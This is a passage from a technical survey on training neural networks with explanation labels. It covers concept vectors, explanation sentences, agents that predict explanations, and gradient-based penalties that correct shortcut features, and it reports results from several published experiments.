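In *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) looked for a better way to combine concept labels made by rules with concept labels made by people. They had about 6 million payments labeled by rules and about 1,300 labeled by people. With a limit of 5% false alarms, the best network trained only on 842 of the hand-labeled payments caught about 15% of the fraud. Most networks trained on 4.8 million rule-labeled payments caught more than 50%, but their concept scores were between 20 and 30%, while a few of the networks trained on hand-labeled payments had scored above 50%. The concept score is mean average precision, which is high when the correct concepts come near the top of the network's ranking.

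The change made the decisions much better because the large dataset had millions of accurate fraud labels. But the explanations got worse, because the concepts assigned by rules overlapped little with those that people had chosen. The best compromise was to train on the large dataset first and then adjust the network on hand-labeled payments only, which restored much of the explanation quality and kept most of the fraud detection.

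Belém and colleagues also give a reason for chaining the layers. If the decision and the explanation come from parallel outputs, the network may learn decisions that have nothing to do with its explanations. In a chain, the decision has to pass through the concept scores, but Balayan and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee that the network bases its decision on what the concepts mean.

### What a fixed list can hold

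With explanation vectors, anyone can read the complete list of possible reasons before the network makes any decisions. Hind and colleagues point out that this lets an auditor ask a lender for every reason it might give for refusing a loan, because TED never creates a new one. If "postcode" is not on the list, no applicant will be given it as a reason, though the network may still use it. Explanations can also be scored exactly, once there is a rule for turning the network's outputs into items on the list.

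However, the list must not include the same reason in different words. Hind and colleagues note that people who write reasons freely may produce both "insufficient salary" and "salary too low". If these were separate classes, a network that gave one for the other would be counted as wrong.

A vector also can't express how its items relate to each other. From the label (1, 1, 0, 0), a loan applicant can learn that both salary and debt were problems, but not whether a better-paid job would be enough or whether she must also pay off the debt. In the gift story, the vector for the relevant variables contains `$w` but none of the steps that show why `$w` matters. Another story could produce the same vector through different steps. More entries could record some of this, but somebody would have to think of each one in advance.

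The accuracy figures for all these systems come from experiments done between 2017 and 2021. None of the networks was a pretrained language model, so the F-score of .09 doesn't show what a current model could learn from the same vectors. Choosing good questions is still difficult, as Huang and colleagues found in 2026 with much stronger models, and the limits on what a list can express apply to any network.

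Like the earlier JOEL, *DiConStruct* (2024) explains fraud decisions with concepts, but its training targets are probabilities between 0 and 1 from models called concept teachers. A target of 0.7 can represent uncertainty about a concept, whereas a label made by a rule must be 0 or 1. The researchers checked the result against 2,643 transactions annotated by fraud analysts. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), the vector marks which parts of an image justify its label. The paper reports that earlier methods, which add a loss for relying on other parts, often do no better than training on labels alone and sometimes do worse.

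Two systems keep a separate output for the prediction but write the explanation in words. *WeNLEX* (2026) writes one explanation for each condition that a classifier finds in a chest X-ray. It can be trained together with the classifier or afterwards, with the classifier fixed. *CLSGen* (2026) trains a language model to output both a class probability and a written explanation. Its explanation labels come from a language model that answers each training question up to a set number of times. The first explanation that has the right format and comes with the right answer becomes the label, and the example is dropped if there is none. A program can still check the answer exactly, but this filter doesn't check whether the explanation is right.

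## Training on explanations in words

Rosenbaum and colleagues left training a network on U, the simulator's comments in English, to later work, and no later paper seems to have done it. But other researchers have used sentences from similar programs, and their results give some idea of what words add to a vector.

### The loss for a sentence

A network usually writes a sentence one word at a time. At each position it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on its input x and on the words so far. The loss for a sentence of T words is

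L_words = − Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1), x), summed over t = 1, …, T

A term is large when the network gave the correct next word a low probability. Because the terms are summed, a long explanation adds more to the loss than a short one. Without a suitable weight, the explanation loss can outweigh the prediction loss.

The e-QRAQ vector loss treats each item separately. Suppose a network has narrowed the relevant variables to two equally likely pairs, `$a` and `$b` or `$c` and `$d`. Squared error pushes all four outputs toward 0.5. None exceeds the threshold, so the explanation is an empty list. A network that writes sentences would learn to give `$a` and `$c` equal probability as the first variable, and to follow `$a` with `$b` and `$c` with `$d`, because each word's probability depends on the words before it. It would always name a pair that belongs together, but it would name the wrong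 pair half the time, and readers couldn't tell from the sentence that it was guessing.

### One e-QRAQ sentence in bits

The wording of the e-QRAQ examples suggests that the simulator fills in templates. If so, the story, the hidden names and the Agent's move determine each comment, so the comment can't add any information to them.

In the earlier story, `$V0`, who is either Silvia or Maria, goes from the porch to the boudoir. When the Agent asks who `$V0` is, the User replies that it is Silvia and adds, in a 28-word comment, that the query was helpful, that `$V0` is Silvia "and not Maria", and that Maria can "therefore not be in the boudoir".

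A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, and a choice among N equally likely options has log₂ N bits of uncertainty. L_words is also in bits when its logarithms are base 2. The table shows how much of the comment remains uncertain as a network learns more.

| What the network knows | Uncertainty about the comment |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words | 279 bits |
| The templates, the question, its own move, and the people and places in the story | 6.5 bits |
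| All of this, and what follows from the story | 1 bit |
| All of this, and the User's reply | 0 bits |

The first figure comes from 28 words at about 10 bits each. The second assumes the network has learned the templates, which leaves four choices: which of three kinds of feedback the query gets (1.6 bits), which of the story's three people `$V0` is (1.6 bits), which of the other two it is not (1 bit), and which of five places the comment rules out (2.3 bits). A network that can also follow the story can narrow `$V0` to Silvia or Maria. Everything else in the comment depends on which of them it is, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains until the User replies.

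The vectors for the same state need one entry for each of the five places and one for `$V0`, so they hold at most 6 bits. The sentence contains about the same amount of information, and the template accounts for nearly all the rest of the loss. In this example, the loss could fall by 98% before the network learned anything about who went where.

A label can be useful even if it adds no information of its own. The correct answer to the question is also determined by the story and the hidden names, but it is useful as a label because the network hasn't yet learned to compute it. The comparison does mean, however, that a templated sentence contains no information that a vector lacks, so any advantage must come from how the sentence presents the information.

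### What words can express, and what they cost

*CLEVR* is a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with questions about them. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) added 3.6 million explanations for 850,000 picture-question pairs. CLEVR includes a complete description of every picture and a small program for every question. For example, to find how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball, the program finds the ball, finds everything to its right, keeps the cyan objects and counts them. Salewski and colleagues reran these programs and recorded the objects that each step returned. They then dropped the properties that didn't matter for the question and put the rest into a template. In this example, the explanation mentions a cyan cylinder on the right side of the purple metallic ball.

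This explanation would be hard to express as a vector. A vector with one entry each for "cyan", "cylinder", "purple", "metallic" and "ball" would be the same if the cylinder were purple and metallic and the ball were cyan. CLEVR has 96 combinations of shape, color, size and material, so a vector that recorded which properties belong to which object would need 96 × 96 = 9,216 entries just for "one object is to the right of another". Sentences can express all of these with 15 words for the properties and a few more to connect them.

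Sentences can also refer to what the network has just done, as U does when it calls a query helpful. In principle, they can include reasons that nobody listed in advance, because a person or a large language model writing a rationale can mention anything. This advantage largely disappears when a program writes the sentences from a template, which contains only words its author supplied.

The main drawback is that the word-by-word loss penalizes a network for wording the same reason differently from the label, for example by writing "salary too low" when the label is "insufficient salary". Salewski and colleagues deliberately varied the templates, synonyms and order of objects, and sampled up to ten explanations per question. If ten wordings are equally likely, the choice between them adds 3.3 bits of loss that training cannot remove, which is more than the 1 bit of real uncertainty in the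 e-QRAQ comment.

Scoring has the same problem. If the reference is "There is a red cube", then "There is a red box" and "There is a blue cube" each differ from it by one word. Only the first is correct, because CLEVR treats "box" and "cube" as synonyms, but a score that counts matching words rates both the same. Having several references per question helps, and Salewski and colleagues studied how the scores change with the number of references. They also kept the question's wording in the explanation, so that an object the question calls "small" doesn't become "tiny".

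Two existing systems were trained to answer and explain jointly. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023) reports that they did well on easy questions and on categories, but that counting was a main weakness. An explanation for a counting question has to mention every object that should be counted, so omitting one makes it wrong.

### Predicting a teacher's reply

A year before e-QRAQ, Weston's *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) trained a memory network on a simulated teacher's replies. In one story, John moves to the bathroom, and the learner says he is in the hallway. The teacher just calls this wrong, or adds the correct answer, a hint ("they are upstairs") or a reason ("No, because John moved to the bathroom"), depending on the experiment. A script supplied the learner's answers, which were right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. In a follow-up, *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*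 (2016), the network instead updated itself during the conversation and applied what it had learned in the next episode.

Weston's method, *forward prediction*, trains the network to predict the teacher's reply to a given answer. The network first computes a probability p_i for each candidate answer i, as it would if it were answering itself. It then combines the candidates into one vector,

o = Σ p_i · (y_i + β · [i is the answer given])

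where y_i is the vector for candidate i, β is a learned marker, and the bracket is 1 for the answer that the learner gave and 0 for all others. If the network considers that answer likely, o contains a lot of the marker, which is a sign that the teacher will approve. The network uses o to choose a reply from a list of whole sentences, so it doesn't write the reply word by word. Errors in predicting replies also adjust the layers that compute p_i. After training, Weston removed the extra layers and used the network to answer questions.

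Weston's network receives the move as input and has to predict only what comes next. This avoids a difficulty with U, which the e-QRAQ Agent would have to output together with its move.

The table shows the accuracy of the answers when the script had been right 10% of the time. The "combined" method also imitates answers that earned a reward.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Stories, forward prediction | Stories, combined | Movies, forward prediction | Movies, combined |
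|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" only | 54% | 92% | 34% | 53% |
| With a hint | 99% | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| With a reason | 99% | 99% | 44% | 53% |
| With the correct answer | 96% | 100% | 57% | 65% |

In these experiments, reasons helped most when the network had little else to learn from. Without rewards, they made a large difference on the stories and a smaller one on about 96,000 questions about movies. With rewards, they added nothing on the movies, where a plain "wrong" also led to 53%. They helped when the script had been right only 1% of the time (40% with reasons, 34% without), but not when it had been right half the time (66% with reasons, 68% without).

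Forward prediction works without rewards, even though the network gets no signal that "yes" is better than "no". Weston's explanation is that a network can't predict whether the teacher will approve an answer unless it can work out the right one. He also suspected that the script made this easier by spreading its wrong answers evenly. To test this, he took a script that was right half the time and made half of its wrong answers "bathroom". Accuracy on the stories with plain yes-or-no replies fell from 93% to 68%.

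### Agents that predict explanations of their choices

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues found much larger effects in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2022). Their agents move around a room with four objects and have to pick the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, while each shape, texture and position is shared by two objects. An agent that looks at only three objects can't tell which feature is unique and which is shared. The agents learn by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 for a wrong one.

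During training, the environment generates two kinds of sentence, which correspond roughly to U\* and U. When the agent is next to an object, a *property explanation* describes it ("This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner"). After the agent has chosen, a *reward explanation* gives the reason for the result ("Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped"). A small extra network attached to the output of the agent's memory learns to predict these sentences word by word.

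The agent doesn't receive the explanations as input, and the sentences it predicts don't feed into its actions. Training on explanations can affect its behavior only by changing the layers that produce both the actions and the predicted sentences. In most experiments, Lampinen and colleagues weighted the explanation loss by about 0.03, so that the weighted loss was about as large as the other losses early in training.

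| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experimenting, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experimenting, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Random choice among four objects would be right 25% of the time. In the 2D room, agents trained without explanations learned the task when the odd object differed in position and partly learned it when the object differed in color. They hardly learned it when the object differed in shape or texture.

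The tasks in the last two rows require the agent to find out which feature matters. Each episode has four trials and a hidden rule, for example that only shape counts. In the first three trials, the agent can use a "magic wand" once to change an object's color, shape or texture. When all the objects look the same, it can change one object's shape and then pick it, and a reward means that shape is the rule. In the hard version, the features come in pairs, so changing an object makes its former partner the odd one out, and the agent has to pick that partner. The last trial has no wand and ten times the reward. Here the reward explanations also include the rule ("incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares"). Agents that predicted only property explanations learned nothing on the hard levels.

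In another experiment, the correct object during training was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of them. Separate groups of agents also predicted explanations that mentioned only color, only shape or only texture. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture.

| Feature | Agents that chose by it, no explanations | Agents that chose by it, after explanations about it |
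|---|---|---|
| Color | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The figures are shares of choices. Every group received the same rewards during training, so the explanations must have caused the difference. The result is also relevant to faithfulness, because an agent that had learned to explain its choices by texture usually chose by texture, although nothing in its design forced its explanations to match its choices.

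### What made the explanations work

Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls. In one, the environment supplied sentences that were possible in the current room but unrelated to what the agent was doing. Agents still learned the basic task, but much more slowly, and they didn't learn to experiment at all. Sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms were no better than no sentences. These sentences used the same templates as the real explanations, so the benefit can't have come from learning the templates.

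Giving the agent explanations as input didn't help either. When the agent also had to predict the explanations, having them as input made learning worse, presumably because the agent could copy them without working anything out.

The amount of information in explanations doesn't account for their benefit. All agents in the main 2D experiments learned to reconstruct the image they saw, which provides far more bits per step than a short sentence, but those without explanations still did badly. Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching the features through practice, with half of the episodes asking for, say, a red object, but this made little difference to performance on the odd-one-out task.

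The explanations were unnecessary in easier tasks. When only position and color ever mattered, agents without explanations learned just as fast. Many of these comparisons use two to five training runs per condition, so small differences mean little, but the main effects are far larger than the variation between runs.

None of the controls replaced the sentences with vectors. A property explanation in the 2D room gives one of 19 colors, one of 11 shapes, one of 6 textures and one of 4 positions. That is about 12 bits, and a vector with 40 entries could hold the same content. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions in some other form "could likely serve the same purpose" if they highlighted the same features. Their results are strong evidence for using explanations as training targets, but don't show that the explanations have to be in words.

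### Why explanations often add nothing

Researchers who worked with text had seen much less benefit. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed four papers on training networks to output human-written explanations, including the e-SNLI and WT5 papers. None had found that this improved the answers. Lampinen and colleagues cite this as a finding by Hase and Bansal, but Hase and Bansal were reporting other researchers' results and used explanations as inputs in their own experiments.

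These experiments used an artificial task. The network receives a list of 20 numbers and has to decide, for example, whether it contains more 80s than 40s. A code at the start of the list determines which numbers to compare, and the explanation for each training example gives the numbers for its code. For a new list, the network retrieves explanations from the training set and takes them as input along with the list. It reached 98% accuracy. Without explanations, accuracy was about 37 percentage points lower, and ten times as many training examples raised it to only 87%.

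On three real datasets, retrieval produced no significant gain. With all the training data, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.4% on e-SNLI and from 88.3% to 88.6% on TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organizations, and didn't change on SemEval, a similar dataset. TACRED and SemEval had only about 200 explanations each, so they were weak tests, but e-SNLI had an explanation for every training example.

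The two papers seem to contradict each other, since Lampinen and colleagues' agents benefited from explanations as targets but not as inputs. Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement about inputs. In the artificial task, an explanation contains a fact that the network would otherwise have to infer from about ten examples, and the network can look the fact up again during the test. In the odd-one-out task, everything the agent needs is already in the room, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an input is easier to ignore than a target.

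When explanations are used as training targets, how much they help probably depends most on how much other supervision the network receives. The networks in the reviewed papers received the correct answer for every example. Lampinen's agents received only one number after a whole sequence of actions, so a sentence naming the relevant feature gave them much more information. Weston's results are consistent with this, since reasons helped most when rewards were absent or rare. The e-QRAQ results are too, since that network trained on the correct move at every turn and gained nothing from explanations.

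Prior knowledge may also matter. Hase and Bansal (2022) suggest in a later version of their paper that pretrained language models may already contain what the explanations would teach them, or may be able to learn it from the questions and answers alone. Lampinen's agents, by contrast, started with no knowledge of language or objects. Hase and Bansal also acknowledge that researchers may not yet have found the right way to use explanations.

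The choice of test could also hide a benefit. In the experiment on color, shape and texture, all the agents could have succeeded in rooms like those in training, whichever feature they used. The explanations' effect appeared only when the features were no longer correlated. Hase and Bansal ran a similar experiment with explanations as inputs. When the relevant pair of numbers and an irrelevant pair always agreed during training, the explanations didn't lead the network to rely on the relevant pair, and test accuracy stayed at about 75%.

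*VQA-E* (Li, 2018) is one exception to the pattern. It reports that explanations improved answers to questions about photographs, even though the network also received the correct answers. A program derived these explanations from captions people had written for the photographs. Salewski and colleagues comment that the explanations resemble descriptions of the image, so the gain may have come from extra information about the picture. No experiment has varied supervision, prior knowledge and the type of test separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

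### Words compared with programs

*Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) comes closest to testing whether the words themselves matter. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. The researchers trained agents to do a task and also predict representations of its description, to see whether this would make their biases more like people's. The descriptions were either sentences from human participants or programs that generate the task.

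Training on sentences and training on programs both made the agents more human-like. Programs worked better when they could use a library of reusable routines, such as ones for a line, a shape or a letter. The library makes descriptions shorter, just as the word "square" replaces instructions for drawing four sides. The benefit seems to depend on these abstractions, which both programs and sentences can express.

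Someone has to choose the abstractions before a program can write the sentences. The researchers identify this as the difficulty with synthetic descriptions, whereas the participants in their study chose abstractions without being asked. In e-QRAQ, Rosenbaum and colleagues made this choice when they decided that explanations would consist of possible answers and relevant variables. Their simulator could still provide the missing comparison between words and vectors. A template could turn each U\* list into a sentence such as "The gift is in the park or the bank", and the same network could then train on the same content in either form.

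## Correcting which input features a model relies on

Lampinen and colleagues changed which features their agents relied on by training them to predict explanations. A more direct way is to compute an *attribution*, a score for how much each input feature influenced the output. A real or simulated user marks the features that should not have mattered, and training continues until those features score low. A separate procedure computes the attribution from the network, so the network doesn't learn to output an explanation itself.

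### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient as the attribution. It measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The label for each example is a mask A, with a 1 for every feature that should be irrelevant and a 0 for the rest. For one example, the loss is

L = −Σ_k y_k log ŷ_k + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

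The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where ŷ_k is the network's probability for class k and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term measures how fast the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes with each feature d. Multiplying by A_d removes unmarked features, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, a common precaution against overfitting.

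Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should often be small when the network's prediction is confident. If a mask contains only zeros, the second term of the loss is zero, so the training set can include examples that nobody has marked.

Researchers normally choose a weight such as λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading feature, the network that scores best may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, a tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference, but a far higher value reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

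A network could also learn to predict the marked features as a second output, as in joint training. Hartmann and Sonntag found one study on text, by Pruthi and colleagues in 2022, that compared this method with constraining the attributions. Predicting the marks took more training examples and worked slightly less well.

### Two features that predict equally well

Suppose a classifier has to recognize photographs of horses from two features. x₁ is 1 if the animal has the shape of a horse and −1 otherwise. x₂ is 1 if there is a source tag in the corner and −1 otherwise. In the training set, all the horse photographs have a tag and no others do, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The classifier computes the probability of "horse" as

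p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

On the training set, p depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. The table compares three classifiers for which this sum is 4.

| w₁ (shape), w₂ (tag) | Cross-entropy in training | Penalty for using the tag, before multiplying by λ₁ | Probability of "horse" for a horse without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 98% |
| 2, 2 | 0.018 | 3.7 | 50% |
| 0, 4 | 0.018 | 14.9 | 2% |

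The penalty comes from the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x₂, which is w₂(1 − 2p). For a training photograph of a horse, p is 0.982, so the squared derivative is about 0.93 · w₂².

The three classifiers have the same cross-entropy, so the training labels can't distinguish them. The third term of the loss is lowest for the second classifier, because 2² + 2² is less than 4². If the user marks the tag, the first classifier has the lowest loss as long as λ₁ is much larger than λ₂. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 0.0001 in most of their experiments.

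They tested the same idea on images of 5 × 5 colored pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same color and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the masks marked the corners, it switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some.

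Masks that covered everything except the corners also reduced the amount of data needed. With them, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy on small datasets, probably because the remaining rule is harder to learn.

### One round of interactive correction

In these experiments, the masks existed before training. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) instead collect corrections during training, an approach they call *explanatory interactive learning*. A round of their method, CAIPI, could go like this for the horse photographs.

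1. The model picks an unlabeled photograph whose label would be informative, usually one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts "horse".
3. A program called LIME explains the prediction. It makes many copies of the photograph with parts hidden, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The parts with the largest weights are the explanation. Here they are the horse's head and the tag.
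4. The user checks both. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the right label and ignores the explanation. If both are right, she has nothing to correct. In this case the prediction is right but the explanation is partly wrong, so she marks the tag.
5. A program makes several copies of the photograph with random pixels in place of the tag, and labels them all "horse".
6. The model retrains on the larger training set, and the next round begins.

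The copies in step 5 are *counterexamples*, and training on them lets ordinary prediction loss replace the gradient penalty. In the two-feature example, a counterexample could have x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and the label "horse". Its cross-entropy is 0.018 for the classifier that uses only the shape, 0.69 for the one that uses both features, and 4.0 for the one that uses only the tag. This method also works for models without gradients.

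Teso and Kersting also let the program replace the marked part with the same part of another example from the same class. That would not help here, because the other horse photographs have tags too.

### Masks in place of a user

To test such methods, researchers usually add a misleading feature in a known place, so that a program can stand in for the user. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) added a patch of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training set but was random in the test set. The simulated annotator always gave the right label and marked every part of the picture that the explanation wrongly included.

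| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| One counterexample per picture | 93% | 82% |
| Three counterexamples per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Five counterexamples per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89% | 85% |

The corrected networks did worse in training because they could no longer rely on the patch. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the test with another network, which reached 89.1% accuracy on the test set when trained on pictures without patches. When trained on pictures with patches, it reached 58.3% without correction and 89.4% with the gradient penalty, so the penalty restored essentially all of the lost accuracy.

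Schramowski and colleagues also worked with a biologist to correct a shortcut that had not been added deliberately. Their network classified images of sugar beet leaves as healthy or diseased with 99% accuracy, but attributions showed that it recognized diseased leaves mainly by the gel underneath them. The biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification, and this single decision provided a mask for every image. After retraining with the gradient penalty, the network was 95% accurate.

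All their images contained the gel, so they tested the network by painting over the background. Correction raised accuracy from 50% to 82% when they used the average color of the whole image, but only from 81% to 87% when they used the average color of the background. The size of the benefit therefore depends a lot on the fill color. A second network, which used ordinary color images, kept using the background to some extent under every setting they tried.

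Ross and colleagues also tested a version of the method that needs no user. They trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients, and trained another network to avoid relying on them. On handwritten digits with similar patches, the second network was as accurate as one trained on digits without patches. But repeating this step does not identify which network relies on the right features, and in later repetitions some networks began to use the patches again.

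### Language models as the user

Marking every image takes an expert a long time. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) have the expert write one description of each class, and GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, marks the images. One of their examples is a network that grades knee X-rays partly by a hospital tag in the corner.

The method first computes attributions and groups the influential pixels into regions. GPT-4o receives the X-ray, the regions, the correct class and the expert's description, and assesses whether each region is relevant. A second call to a language model converts this assessment into a yes or no for each region. The regions judged irrelevant become the mask A in Ross and colleagues' loss.

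Koebler and colleagues pick the training examples on which the network is most confident. They assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than real features, so a network should be confident when it uses one. CAIPI usually picks examples on which the model is uncertain, so it could miss many cases of a reliable shortcut.

In the reported experiments, the method substantially reduced reliance on misleading features in both artificial and real datasets. But any mistake GPT-4o makes directly causes an error in the mask, and GPT-4o judges only the regions that the attribution method has found.

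*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, likewise expects such models to remove the need for hand-drawn masks, and it guides the network with concepts instead of coarse regions. Masks could also come from a program that divides images into objects. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that such programs don't take the task into account. In one picture of dogs, the mask mostly covered the surroundings. They therefore train a second network to draw masks that keep the parts from which the classifier can recognize the correct class and remove the rest. These masks fit the task, but they would also keep a source tag that appears in every horse photograph, because the classifier can recognize the class from it.

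### Do the marked regions matter?

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) presents the main objection to this approach. VQA, or visual question answering, means answering questions about images. Networks often answer from the question alone. For example, if the answer to most sports questions in the training set is "tennis", a network can learn to answer "tennis" without using the image. Networks that do this score worse on a dataset called VQA-CPv2, because its common answers differ between training and testing.

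Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both train the network to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider important. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed the importance scores, so the least relevant regions counted most. In two others, they used random scores, which stayed fixed in one and changed with every pass through the data in the other. Without any of this training, test accuracy was 40.1%.

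| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows were not statistically significant. For each method, the networks trained on people's regions and those trained on the wrong regions were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

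Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization: the extra loss stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70 and 76%. They argue that the network relied less on which answers were common in training, which helped on a test set where different answers were common. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same, the extra training reduced accuracy from 64.4% to between 59 and 62%.

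They then found strong evidence for their account with a loss that uses no regions and pushes the network's score for every answer, including the correct one, toward zero. Applying this loss to only 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%, about as much as HINT and SCR did.

The choice of regions had some effect on the attributions. After training on the regions people had marked, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, higher shares than after training on the wrong regions. But this improvement had no visible effect on accuracy.

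The same objection doesn't undermine the experiments with patches. Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that covered only part of the patch, and arbitrary masks, much as Lampinen and colleagues had tried irrelevant sentences. The table gives the change in test accuracy on the clothing pictures, in percentage points. Grad-CAM is an attribution method that uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map of important regions, and CDEP penalizes another kind of attribution.

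| Method | Arbitrary masks | Incomplete masks | Correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Counterexamples | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |
| CDEP | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |

Nearly all of the gain from the input-gradient and counterexample methods depended on marking the right pixels. CDEP gained two thirds as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, so Friedrich and colleagues question its reliability.

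The location of the shortcut probably explains much of the difference from Shrestha and colleagues' results. A mask can cover the patch because it is in the image. In VQA-CPv2, the shortcut is in the wording of the question, which a mark on the image can't cover, so making a network more sensitive to the tennis racket doesn't stop it from also using the word "sport".

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, reply that marked regions can help if the training also controls how the network behaves when the image changes. Their network has to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be as uncertain as possible when those regions are missing, and keep its answer when unimportant regions change. They also train its attributions to match people's marks. They report higher accuracy both on test data that resemble the training data and on test data that don't. The first gain matters more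 for their reply, because the regularization that Shrestha and colleagues describe lowered accuracy on test data that resemble the training data.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) uses a similar idea to test networks after training. Its *counterfactual test* changes part of the input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. A network passes on a question if its answer stays the same when it receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones. A network that always outputs "tennis" fails because its answer never changes.

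### Incomplete masks and misleading attributions

When the masks for the clothing pictures were incomplete, the input-gradient penalty lost about a fifth of its benefit, the Grad-CAM penalty more than a third, and counterexamples almost all of it. Counterexamples lost the most because part of the patch remains in each copy and still indicates the class. These results only partly support Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones.

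A mask also can't cover a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Friedrich and colleagues penalized a network for using the colored patches beside skin lesions in photographs. The network's attributions then highlighted the photographs' dark corners, which may be another shortcut. A mask that covers too much can discourage the network from using relevant features. Hong and colleagues prove that losing some of these features never makes the best possible predictor more accurate on familiar data, and makes it less accurate if the lost features contain information that the rest lack.

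All of this depends on the attribution accurately showing which input features the network relies on. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three attribution methods highlighted the patch on handwritten digits, with lower scores being better.

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
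| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |

Each penalty almost removed the patch from the attribution it was based on, but the other two methods still highlighted it. A developer who checked only the attribution used in training would think the correction had worked better than it appears to under the other two methods.

On the digits, the network trained with the input-gradient penalty reached 98.8% test accuracy, the same as a network trained without patches, so LIME probably overstates how much the penalized network still used the patch. On the skin photographs, the same penalty halved the input-gradient score (33.2 to 16.6) but hardly changed the LIME score (63.6 to 58.9). Accuracy didn't improve, and there was no version of the dataset without colored patches for comparison, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduced the network's use of them.

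Input gradients can also miss a shortcut completely, because they describe only the effect of small changes. In the digit experiment by Ross and colleagues, the patch had a brightness of 180 for a 3 and 155 for a 4. A network could respond in steps, giving one answer for brightnesses near 180 and another for those near 155. Its gradient with respect to the patch would be zero at both values, and so would the penalty, even though switching between the two values would change the answer. The high test accuracy suggests that this rarely happened in their experiment. Counterexamples would reveal such a network, because they change the patch by larger amounts.

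To find out which attribution methods make such mistakes, researchers need networks for which they already know what features the output depends on. *GridVQA-X* (2026) uses a loss on image regions to train one network to rely on the right regions and another to rely on planted shortcuts. An attribution method should be able to distinguish the two.

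## Training on the reasoning steps of a solver or a larger model

A program that solves a problem can also record its steps in a *trace*. The trace can serve as an explanation label if the network learns to write it before the answer. A language model then takes the trace it has written as input when it produces the answer, so the answer can use whatever the trace contains. In e-QRAQ, by contrast, the explanation didn't feed into the move. Several experiments have tested how much the answer uses the trace.
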